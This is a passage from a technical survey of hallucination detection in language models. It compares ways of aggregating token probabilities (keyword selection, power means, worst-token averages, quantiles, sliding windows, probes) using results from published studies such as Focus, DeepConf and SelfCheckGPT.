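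In this test, the system checked every concept, whatever its score, so the 88% figure measures how well the search and the questions worked, not how useful the token probabilities were. Skipping the concepts with high probabilities saves searches but can only lower the share of false concepts the system finds.

The repair step corrected 58% of the flagged sentences that were false and introduced an error into 3% of those that were correct. Some repairs were incomplete. For the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith, the model corrected the birthplace and year of birth but still gave the wrong year for the start of his career.

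With the whole system running, the share of false sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. Finding 86% of the false sentences and fixing 58% of those would by itself remove only about half of the errors, leaving roughly a quarter of all sentences false. The rest of the improvement probably came from repairing errors before they led to others, since the model wrote each new sentence after the previous ones had been repaired. In the unrepaired articles, a sentence was more likely to be false if an earlier one was.

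Two smaller tests gave similar results. On 50 sentences from Vicuna 13B, the error rate fell from 56% to 18%. On 50 questions that require combining facts, GPT-3.5 was wrong 54% of the time alone, 38% when it received search results for the question, and 26% when the system checked each step of its answer. All of these figures describe models available in 2023. Current models probably differ in how often they make such errors and how well they can extract and check concepts.

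### Letting the probabilities choose the tokens

FLARE, the search system of Jiang and colleagues, has no extraction step, so an improbable token triggers a search whether it is part of a name or an unusual adverb. It can react to a false verb that a list of names would omit, but harmless wording will also trigger some searches.

One version of FLARE picks out key phrases, but only after an improbable token has triggered a search. It takes each stretch of improbable tokens and asks a language model for a question that the stretch would answer. If the draft says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania and the university's name is improbable, the search query becomes a question about which university he attended. Using these questions worked about as well as deleting the improbable tokens from the query. On ambiguous questions with a hint about the ambiguity, the scores were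 46.2 with questions and 45.7 with deletion, and on summaries both scored 53.4 for factual consistency.

The gains from FLARE varied by task:

| Task | No search | One search at the start | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 72.9 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | 33.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Summaries of a topic (WikiAsp) | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 |

The first two rows give exact-match scores and the last gives factual consistency. Except on the yes-or-no questions, most of the benefit came from searching at all. FLARE brought no significant gain on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of short dialogue turns, or on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their rule with one that considers only key concepts, so these results don't show which choice of tokens is better.

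### Averaging over keywords

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, kept the average but restricted it to keywords. Their method, Focus, uses the language-processing library spaCy to find named entities of 18 types, such as people, places and dates, along with all other nouns. It gives each keyword the score

sₜ + exp(Hₜ)

and averages these scores over the keywords in a sentence or passage. The exponential greatly increases the influence of uncertain steps. A token the model was sure of scores about 1, while a choice among twenty equally likely years scores 3 + 20 = 23.

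This formula counteracts some dilution even when every word is scored. Under the earlier assumptions about the alternatives at each step, the average over all ten words is 3.4 for sentence A and 2.5 for sentence B, which ranks them correctly. Averaging over only the keywords raises A to 6.7 and leaves B at 2.5.

Focus changes the scores in three other ways. First, each keyword inherits a penalty from earlier keywords, weighted by the model's attention to them. This is meant to catch errors that follow from earlier errors. In one biography, a sentence placed a man in India's delegation to the United Nations in 1951, and the next sentence repeated this almost word for word with 1952. The repetition made the second sentence easy to predict, so it scored only 1.36 without the penalty, but 53.53 with it.

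The second change inserts the type of each named entity in front of it before the model computes the probabilities. After "born in", the model then divides most of the probability among dates such as "1992" instead of sharing it between dates and towns. Claim-conditioned probability has a similar aim. The third change adjusts the probabilities for how rare each token is in ordinary text.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested them on the SelfCheckGPT data. GPT-3 wrote the passages, and LLaMA 30B supplied the probabilities. The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve (out of 100) for finding false and true sentences. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's score and its human rating.

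| Score | False sentences | True sentences | Passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 | 0.51 |
| Keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 | 0.56 |
| With the penalty | 86.7 | 54.9 | 0.59 |
| With entity types | 88.9 | 65.1 | 0.77 |
| With token rarity | 89.8 | 65.7 | 0.77 |

Choosing keywords made little difference at sentence level. It raised the area for false sentences by less than a point and lowered the area for true ones. It helped more with whole passages, but the later steps contributed most of the improvement. Keyword selection may have added little because the exponential had already made the most uncertain tokens dominate the average. Many sentences in this data are also entirely made up, so their errors are not confined to one or two names.

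Later tests of Focus give different results for how much it helps. On Yeh and colleagues' labelled biographies, it reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.57 each for surprisal, entropy and claim-conditioned probability. It was the best method for every model family they tried. At the threshold with the best F1 score, it caught 66% of the false entities, and 38% of the entities it flagged were false, about twice the precision of surprisal.

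Much of this advantage may come from recognising which kinds of word are more likely to be wrong. The labelled units include prepositions and other function words, which are rarely false, and Focus gives these a score of zero. A detector that marked every noun, name and number, without using any probabilities, would have an AUROC of a little over 0.6, by a rough calculation from the error rates of different word types. Focus does much better, but Yeh and colleagues found that it often flagged correct names. In one example, it marked "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" as suspect although both were right.

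*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* reports a much smaller advantage for Focus on whole outputs. Over 12 datasets, Focus averaged 0.392 and perplexity 0.385. Focus was worse than perplexity on seven, equal on one and better on four. Its higher average comes mostly from two datasets, the science questions of SciQ (0.434 against 0.234) and the medical questions of MedQuAD (0.514 against 0.397).

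### The tokens that decide whether an answer is right

It is easier to say which tokens matter when a text answers a question. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines the exact-answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything written afterwards. If a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". Another language model extracts these tokens after seeing a few examples, and people use the definition to check its output by hand.

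The table gives the AUROC of the minimum and the mean, computed over the whole answer and then over the exact-answer tokens only. It covers two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both trained to follow instructions. The paper labels the scores "Logits", so the scores may be computed from the values before the softmax instead of from probabilities.

| Score | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, Winobias | Llama, maths |
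| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, all tokens | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mean, exact answer | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Minimum, all tokens | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Minimum, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The minimum over the exact answer was the best of the four on trivia and mathematics for both models. Restricting the score to the exact answer raised the minimum's AUROC by an average of 0.075 across the six columns, compared with 0.012 for the mean. The restriction removes harmless tokens that could have set the minimum, but the mean can still hide uncertainty about the start of a name.

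Neither score worked well on Winobias, where the model has to choose which of two people named in the question a pronoun refers to. As with yes-or-no questions, a model that favors neither answer can still give its choice a probability of about 0.5, and a model that follows a stereotype may give a wrong answer a high probability. Scoring only the exact answer tokens can't help much when their probabilities contain so little information about errors.

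A probe of the activations at the last exact-answer token did better than scores based on the logits, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on Winobias and 0.83 to 0.95 on the other two datasets. However, Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of task did not carry over to tasks that need different skills, where they did no better than the logit-based scores and sometimes worse.

A detector can also learn which tokens to use. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains the choice of tokens together with a detector that takes the model's activations as input. It selects the tokens in wrong answers that are most typical of the error and the tokens in correct answers that look most like errors, so the detector learns to separate the hardest cases. This avoids a fixed extraction rule but requires labelled answers and access to the activations.

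### Comparing probabilities with probes on the same entities

The study by Obeso and colleagues is a demanding test of token probabilities because the detector has to tell false names, dates and citations from true ones. Its score isn't raised by easy tokens such as prepositions, which are usually right. Every method scores an entity by its most suspect token, so the token-probability scores have the advantages of minimum aggregation. Token-probability methods also don't have to find the entities themselves.

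One study trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token. It also trained a stronger version that makes small changes to the model's weights using LoRA. Early in training, the probes learn from the label of every token. Later, they learn from only the highest-scoring token in each entity.

This table shows the share of errors each method caught in text from Llama-3.3-70B while wrongly flagging 10% of correct items. The first column uses surprisal or token entropy, whichever did better.

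| Data | Token probabilities | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 30% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 24% | 65% | 71% |
| Trivia | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 43% | 69% | 65% |

The gap is widest on long answers, where the linear probe detected more than twice as many false entities as token probabilities did. Even with the entities already located, token probabilities missed at least 70% of the false ones in these answers.

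The comparison may somewhat overstate the probes' advantage. They learned from thousands of examples, while surprisal and entropy had no training. The same automatic procedure labelled the long answers for training and testing, so a probe could score higher by reproducing the procedure's mistakes. A person who independently labelled 50 of the entities agreed with the procedure on 84% of them. The probes' good results on mathematics are harder to explain this way, because they never trained on mathematics problems.

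A probe's performance also depends on its training data. When tested on long text, probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text. But a probe built on one model usually worked almost as well on another model's text, with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop an answer as soon as any token seemed too likely to be wrong. Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of difficult factual questions, and fewer than 30% of those answers were correct. Stopping answers this way raised the accuracy of the remaining ones, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

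### Mistakes in choosing the concepts

If the extraction step misses a false detail, no method of aggregating the remaining tokens' scores can detect it. If an extractor includes 90% of the false details and the detector flags 70% of those, the system finds 63% overall.

Varshney and colleagues compared three extractors on a sentence about a man who worked as a lawyer for the PGA Tour after college and became its Deputy Commissioner in 1989. An entity extractor returned only the organisation and the year, so neither of his jobs would be checked. A keyword extractor found both jobs but also returned "worked" and "eventually". GPT-3.5 listed "college", "lawyer", "PGA Tour", "Deputy Commissioner" and "1989", which is close to what a person would choose. Varshney and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5, but they judged the extractors from examples and did not measure how often each missed a false detail.

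Entity recognisers can also assign the wrong type. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found that spaCy sometimes labelled a television drama, "The Great Ambition", as an organisation. Focus would then insert the wrong type before the title, making the title's probabilities misleading. When a language model extracts the phrases, a program still has to match each one to the original tokens, which fails if the model has reworded it. Obeso and colleagues discarded any phrase they could not match with confidence.

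Errors are most concentrated in names and numbers, but most errors occur elsewhere. In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues studied, 74% of the words lay outside named entities (names, dates and numbers). These words had an error rate of 18%, a little over half the rate inside named entities, so they made up roughly 60% of the false words. Many of these false words were ordinary nouns, which had an error rate of 34%, or adjectives, which had a rate of 29%. Scoring all nouns, as Focus does, therefore covers many errors that scoring only named entities would miss, but it still leaves out the adjectives.

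Scoring only key concepts can also miss errors in verbs. Suppose a flood destroyed a bridge in 1936 and the model writes, "The bridge survived the flood of 1936." An extractor that returns only nouns and dates will find "bridge", "flood" and "1936", which are all correct, so the false word, "survived", does not affect the score. Words such as "never", "before" and "more" can likewise make a sentence false without changing any name or number in it.

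Obeso and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with false relations between real entities. In these cases, their annotating model sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "at his residence in San Diego" in a legal text. This captures errors that would otherwise have no label, but it makes the definition of an entity less clear. If the score takes the maximum, a longer phrase also contains more harmless tokens that could cause a false alarm.

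Even a system that looks up every concept can change what a claim is about. In an article about Harry S. Kennedy, GPT-3.5 called him the 35th US president. Varshney and colleagues' repair step changed the subject to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but useless for an article about Harry.

A false claim can also come from the user's question. When asked why golf balls are bigger than basketballs, GPT-3.5 answered that golf balls need to travel farther. The answer has no name or number to extract, and the false word "bigger" is probably easy to predict because the model is repeating it from the question. Varshney and colleagues handled this by checking the question before the model answered it. They collected 50 questions with false assumptions, all of which GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. GPT-3.5 answered 24% of them correctly when given search results, and 76% when the search results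 were first used to correct the question.

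## Averaging the worst tokens, quantiles and sliding windows

The mean dilutes the effect of a single false token in a long text, while the maximum raises more false alarms as the text grows. Many scores lie between them, and most have a setting that controls how much the most improbable tokens affect the score.

### Power means

Mean surprisal and maximum surprisal are the two ends of one family, the power means. To compute one, raise each surprisal to a power r, average the results and take the r-th root:

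Mᵣ = ((s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + sₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

With r = 1, Mᵣ is the mean surprisal. As r grows, the largest surprisal dominates the sum, and Mᵣ approaches the maximum. Sentence B scores 0.51 at every exponent because all its tokens have the same surprisal. Sentence A, which is false, scores higher than B, and so ranks as more suspect, once r exceeds about 1.27. With r = 2, it scores 0.95.

A higher exponent slows dilution without stopping it. If the other surprisals are close to zero, one token with surprisal s gives a text of n tokens a score of about

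s / n^(1/r)

Doubling the length halves this value when r = 1, but lowers it by only 29% when r = 2 and 21% when r = 3. With r = 2, sentence A looks safer than B again once A has 35 tokens.

A higher exponent also gives more weight to harmless improbable tokens. The earlier 40-token true text with a rare name at probability 0.03 scores worse than A under the maximum, but with r = 2 it scores 0.56, well below A's 0.95. An exponent of 2 ranks both this pair and the pair A and B correctly, which neither the mean nor the maximum does. However, it ranks the true text correctly only because that text is four times as long as A. If the true text had ten tokens, with the other nine at 0.95 as in A, it would score worse than A at any exponent.

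### Averaging only the worst tokens

A detector can also average the k highest token surprisals. This gives the maximum when k = 1 and the mean when k = n, the number of tokens. The two highest of the ten surprisals average 1.52 in sentence A and 0.51 in sentence B.

A fixed number of tokens behaves differently from a fixed share of them. The table extends sentence A with more tokens at probability 0.95.

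| Score | A, 10 tokens | A, 40 tokens | A, 200 tokens | B, 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Power mean, r = 2 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Power mean, r = 3 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worst tenth of tokens | 3.00 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Worst two tokens | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.51 |

Adding harmless tokens to a text doesn't change the average of its two worst tokens, but a long correct text has more chances to contain two improbable tokens. Averaging the worst tenth of tokens avoids much of that problem but brings back dilution. In a 200-token text, for example, a false year would be averaged with 19 harmless tokens.

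Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, averaged over the K least reliable tokens in answers to TruthfulQA. They counted an answer as correct if BLEURT, a neural measure of similarity to reference answers, was above 0.5. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-2 13B:

| Token score | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 | K = 25 | All tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
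| Log-probability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| LogTokU | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Using the least probable token alone was no better than guessing. Averaging the 25 worst tokens did slightly better than averaging all tokens, although the two methods are identical for answers of 25 tokens or fewer. The choice of correctness labels mattered more. When Llama 3 8B replaced BLEURT for labelling correctness, AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56 for log-probability and from 0.73 to 0.59 for entropy.

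Ma and colleagues' method, LogTokU, uses the logits before the softmax. Logits of 20 and 18 produce the same two probabilities as logits of 30 and 28, about 0.88 and 0.12, but LogTokU treats the larger logits as a sign that the model has seen more evidence. When asked to name a president, LLaMA-2 gave its top candidate a probability of only 0.377, since many names would be correct. LogTokU multiplies a measure of how evenly the candidates compete by a measure of how little total evidence there is, so a token looks very unreliable only when both are high. LogTokU helped a lot at K = 25 but hardly at all when averaging over every token. It requires the logits, which most commercial models don't provide.

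Ma and colleagues do not regard their average as settled. They leave to future work whether a sentence with some uncertainty in every word (B) is more reliable than one with a single extremely uncertain word (A).

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities of a fixed share of tokens, the least probable 10%, in each reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer). It uses this average as a measure of confidence and grades the quality of the reasoning only in each model's most confident traces. The 10% figure came from a rough calibration sweep, and anything from 5% to 15% worked about as well. Using the mean log-probability of the whole trace instead ranked the nine models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.983, though the choice of average could still matter for finding individual errors.

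### Quantiles and a learned combination

A quantile score is the value a given fraction of the way up the sorted list of token probabilities. The 0 quantile is the minimum and the 0.5 quantile is the median. Unlike an average of the worst tokens, a quantile doesn't depend on how improbable the tokens below it are. Only a quantile close to zero can detect a single false detail. From the 0.2 quantile upwards, sentence A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.60, so A looks safer even though it is the false one.

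Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, used quantiles to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. The small model, FLAN-T5 Base, answers first, and if its answer scores too low, FLAN-T5 Large answers instead. The researchers plotted answer quality against the share of questions passed on, from none to all, and measured the area under the curve. The table shows the percentage change in this area for each score, compared with passing on questions at random.

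| Dataset | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean | Minimum | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +5.1 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| Swahili questions (TyDiQA) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.0 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

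Over all 17 datasets, the minimum beat the mean on ten, lost on four and tied on three. No single quantile was reliably best.

These results don't transfer directly to hallucination detection, because passing a question to the large model helps only if that model does better. On trivia, the summed log-probability predicted where the large model would do better with an AUROC of 0.31, much worse than guessing. The small model was probably least certain about questions that were too hard for both models. The minimum may have failed on trivia for the same reason, although it could still have been good at detecting wrong answers.

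The translation outputs suggest why different quantiles work on different data. The minimum picked out translations with repeated phrases or with "??" in place of characters the model could not write. The 0.8 quantile picked out short translations, since this model's token probabilities tend to rise as a text goes on and a short text ends before they rise. Length also affected the standard scores, as the sum passed on too many long translations and the mean too many short ones.

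Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to combine the quantiles. Its inputs are 20 quantiles, most of them between 0 and 0.1, plus the sum and the mean. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it learns to predict whether the large model is right and the small one wrong. For translation, it predicts the difference in BLEURT between the two. Feeding the network the full list of probabilities, padded with zeros to a fixed length, worked less well, even when the list was sorted. The tenth probability in a list isn't comparable between a 12-token text and a 50-token text, whereas the 0.1 quantile is.

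The learned rule predicted where the large model would do better, with an AUROC of 0.86 on MNLI, compared with 0.73 for the best single quantile and 0.53 for the mean. On trivia, it reached 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the best quantile and 0.53 for the mean. On German-to-French translation, it only matched the best quantile, at 0.62.

The rule matched or beat all the simple scores on 10 of the 17 datasets, measured by the area under the curve. It lost on all four datasets with fewer than 5,000 training examples, but on only three of the other thirteen. Some of the small datasets had only 500 to 800 test questions, so chance may explain part of this pattern. Still, an untrained score looks like the safer choice when labels are scarce.

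Gupta and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) compared the mean, minimum, maximum, sum and two quantiles in a setting where the same rule has to be used for several tasks. The 0.4 quantile performed about as well as the paper's default rule.

### Sliding windows over long reasoning

A reasoning trace can have thousands of tokens, which makes both false alarms and dilution severe. A sliding window is a compromise that averages over a fixed number of consecutive tokens, then moves along by one token and averages again.

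Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built their method, DeepConf, on such windows. At each step it computes a confidence from the k most probable tokens:

C = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k

High values are supposed to mean that the model is sure. If one token has nearly all the probability, the other candidates have tiny probabilities and therefore large negative logarithms. As *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, this measure is not the surprisal of the token the model wrote. The measure can also go wrong when there are many more candidates than k. With k = 20, a guess among 365 equally likely dates has a confidence of 5.90, while a year with probability 0.95 has a confidence of 5.65 if nineteen others share the rest evenly, so the guess counts as more confident.

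Fu and colleagues compare several ways of turning these values into one score for a trace: the average over the whole trace, the average within the least confident window, the average of the least confident tenth of windows, and the average over the final stretch. Their windows usually contain 2,048 tokens. A shorter trace has only one window, so its score is an ordinary mean.

Windows of this size are meant to find long runs of hesitation, with repeated words such as "wait" and "think again", rather than a single false detail. If the window averaged surprisal, the invented year in sentence A would raise the average by about 0.0014.

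Fu and colleagues used the scores to improve voting. For each problem, they drew 512 traces from a pool of 4,096, kept the most confident 10%, and chose the answer with the highest confidence-weighted vote. The table gives the average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and dataset, mostly mathematics competitions.

| Score used to select and weight traces | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None, plain vote of all 512 | 83.0% |
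| First tenth of the trace | 81.9% |
| Whole trace | 83.9% |
| Least confident tenth of windows | 84.0% |
| Least confident window | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Last tenth of the trace | 84.6% |

Selecting by the least confident window gives a mean accuracy only half a point higher than selecting by the whole-trace average. The window was better in 11 of the 23 combinations, worse in 10 and equal in 2. Nearly all of its lead comes from GPT-OSS-120B on the HMMT 2025 competition, where the window reached 92.0% and the average 80.3%. The plain vote got 92.9% there, so selecting by the average lowered accuracy, and the window mostly avoided that loss. HMMT has 30 problems, so the 11.7-point gap is between three and four of them.

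The paper's main results make the windows look better than this because they compare window scores with filtering to a whole-trace average without it. For example, DeepSeek-8B scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 with the unfiltered average and 93.3% with the filtered windows, but filtering by the average also gave 93.3%.

A window can also stop a bad trace before it is finished, which a whole-trace average can't do. DeepConf completes 16 traces for each problem, sets a threshold from them, and abandons any later trace with a window below it. It also stops sampling once the votes largely agree. Its stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a full vote for DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on four competitions, and accuracy never fell by more than a point. For Qwen3-8B, however, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 4.4 points. Abandoning traces may account for less than half of the token savings.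 For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, it saved 30% by itself, and stopping at agreement raised that to 67%.

### Window scores and the length of a trace

The confidence of the least confident window is still a minimum, so it tends to fall as a trace gets longer. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested how much of DeepConf's signal this length effect explains. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school problems from GSM8K, 16 times each. The AUROC compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

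| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least confident window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Least confident window, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Neither the score nor the average over the whole trace did better than chance once Mallappa removed the part that length predicts.

The minimum over 2,048-token windows depends on a solution's length because confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low for long stretches, and averaging over a window does not remove that drift. If the token values were independent, averaging 2,048 of them would leave so little noise that the minimum would barely depend on length. Mallappa tested this within single MATH500 solutions. As a solution grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of its least confident window fell by 0.74 on average. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which keeps their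 values but removes the drift, it fell by only 0.15.

The study also simulated early stopping and found that it did no better than sampling fewer solutions with the same amount of compute. Fu and colleagues measured their compute savings against a full vote of 512 traces, which is an easier baseline to beat.

These results come from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare. Many solutions were also shorter than one window, including 75% of those that reached an answer on GSM8K. The window could therefore be more useful for the larger models and harder problems that Fu and colleagues studied. Ranking by length takes no extra computation, so it is a sensible minimum baseline for the window.

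The best window size is also uncertain. In the voting experiments, windows of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens gave 83.5%, 84.0% and 84.4%. In Mallappa's tests, shorter windows did better on MATH500 but not on GSM8K. A running average over roughly 256 tokens reached 0.684 on MATH500. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) varied the window size on three datasets, using the least confident tenth of windows. Performance first fell and then rose as the windows grew, so trying two or three nearby sizes could easily miss the best one.

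### Tuning, training and transfer

The plain mean, minimum and maximum need no labelled data to rank texts, but choosing an exponent, a number of worst tokens, a quantile or a window size usually means trying several values on labelled examples. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing two settings on the same answers is less noisy, but a difference of 0.02, like the one Ma and colleagues found between the worst 25 tokens and all tokens, could still be chance. A thousand answers of each kind reduce the standard error to about 0.01.

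Choosing a setting on the test data also makes it look better than it is. Ma and colleagues used K = 25 in their main comparison, which was the best of the values they tried on the same test questions, so a user who has to choose K in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

A trained classifier can use several aggregates and learn how to weight them. *BEACON* (2026) includes the mean, maximum, variance and skewness of token entropy among its features, along with the share of high-entropy tokens. The four features in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* are simpler:

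- the minimum token probability
- the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities
- the largest gap between the most probable candidate and the written token
- the smallest gap between the most and least probable tokens in the vocabulary

A second model reads the text to supply these probabilities, and either logistic regression or a small neural network uses them to classify the text as correct or hallucinated. On HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct texts with hallucinated ones, the classifiers trained on 10% of the data for each task (2,000 examples for summaries). With probabilities from GPT-J, the neural network classified 98% of the remaining summaries correctly.

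No single feature was always best. With GPT-J on summaries, the mean alone also reached 98%, while the minimum alone reached only 50%, which is chance. With BART, a smaller model, the minimum reached 79% and the mean 64%. A rule tuned for one scoring model may therefore fail with another.

The high accuracy on summaries is also suspicious. When the classifier used probabilities computed without the source document, its accuracy was 99% with GPT-J and rose from 77% to 99% with BART. A detector can't check a summary against a document the scoring model hasn't read. The paper suggests that the classifier learned a pattern in how HaluEval's texts were made, which would be useless on other text.

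Tests on other data gave weaker results. On HELM, a set of labelled sentences from six models, the classifier was trained on sentences from five models and tested on those from the sixth. Even with the best scoring model for each case, it outperformed MIND, a detector that uses activations, on only one of the six models. On ordinary user questions, where about 80% of the examples belonged to one class, the neural network had an accuracy of 81% but an F1 score of 1%, because it had learned to give nearly every answer the same label. On single true or false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, it did worse than even the simple baselines when trained on all the other subjects.

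## Grey-box baselines in hallucination detection studies

Much of the evidence on the plain mean and maximum comes from studies that use them as baselines for other hallucination detectors. These scores need no training and almost no extra computation, so a detector that needs more of either is worth using only if it outperforms them. The result of that comparison can depend on which score the researchers chose as the baseline.

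### The SelfCheckGPT biographies

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, their black-box method, on passages that GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote about 238 people from WikiBio, a set of Wikipedia biographies. They picked people from the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure subjects. Annotators rated 516 of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 631 partly wrong and 761 entirely made up.

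The four baselines are the mean surprisal, maximum surprisal, mean entropy and maximum entropy of each sentence, computed from GPT-3's own probabilities. The first three columns of the table show the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100. The last column shows the correlation between a passage's score and its human rating.

| Score | All false sentences | Entirely made-up sentences | True sentences | Passages |
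| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| Mean surprisal | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Maximum surprisal | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| Mean entropy | 80.7 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 85.8 | 32.4 | 50.3 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT, best version | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

Maximum surprisal is the best of the four baselines for finding false sentences, and mean surprisal is the best for finding true ones. Each score produces one ranking of the sentences, but the areas under the precision-recall curves for false and true sentences give most weight to opposite ends of it. A true sentence ranked among the most suspect lowers the precision for false sentences at every later point. The results suggest that one very improbable token is good evidence that a sentence is false, while low mean surprisal is better evidence that a sentence is true than the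 absence of an improbable token.

The second column is a harder test. It leaves out 32 entirely fabricated passages and counts both partly wrong and accurate sentences as negatives, so over half of the negatives contain an error. A sentence with one wrong date should have a high maximum, but because it is labelled negative, that high score counts against the maximum. An entirely made-up sentence probably has many uncertain tokens, which raises its mean. The mean's lead in this column fits the earlier argument that averaging works best when the problem is spread across the sentence.

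For whole passages, the difference between correlations of 0.57 and 0.58 is too small to be meaningful, since a correlation of this size over 238 passages has a standard error of about 0.04. The "maximum" for a passage is itself an average of its sentence maxima.

Sentence length may explain part of the maximum's lead on false sentences. A longer sentence has more details that could be wrong and more tokens that could be improbable. A detector that ranked the sentences by length alone would show how much this matters, but the study compares its scores only with a random ranking.

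The best version of SelfCheckGPT prompts a language model to judge whether each of the 20 sampled passages supports the sentence. It beats every grey-box score by a wide margin, but requires generating 20 more passages and running 20 prompts per sentence. A version that takes less compute counts how often each word occurs in the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word. It scores 85.6 on false sentences, slightly below GPT-3's maximum surprisal, but outperforms maximum surprisal on true sentences (58.5) and passages (0.65).

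### Probabilities from another model

When a company doesn't release its model's token probabilities, a researcher can run the finished text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. Manakul and colleagues tried this with LLaMA 30B on the GPT-3 passages:

| Score from LLaMA 30B | All false sentences | True sentences | Passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean surprisal | 75.4 | 41.3 | 0.22 |
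| Maximum surprisal | 74.0 | 31.1 | −0.23 |
| Mean entropy | 80.8 | 43.0 | 0.34 |
| Maximum entropy | 80.9 | 37.9 | 0.36 |

With LLaMA as the substitute model, maximum surprisal fell from the best score for detecting false sentences to the worst, barely above the random baseline of 73.0. Its correlation for passages was negative, so passages with more surprising tokens tended to be more accurate. Perhaps the accurate biographies contained more specific names that LLaMA had not learned, while the invented biographies were more generic. Results were close to random with two other substitutes, GPT-NeoX and OPT-30B.

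Manakul and colleagues suspect that models differ in style, so that even an ordinary word can be improbable under a model that would have phrased the sentence differently. A short calculation shows why this harms surprisal in particular. If the writer samples a token from its probabilities p and the substitute's probabilities are q, the expected surprisal under the substitute is

−Σ p(v) ln q(v) = H(p) + D(p, q)

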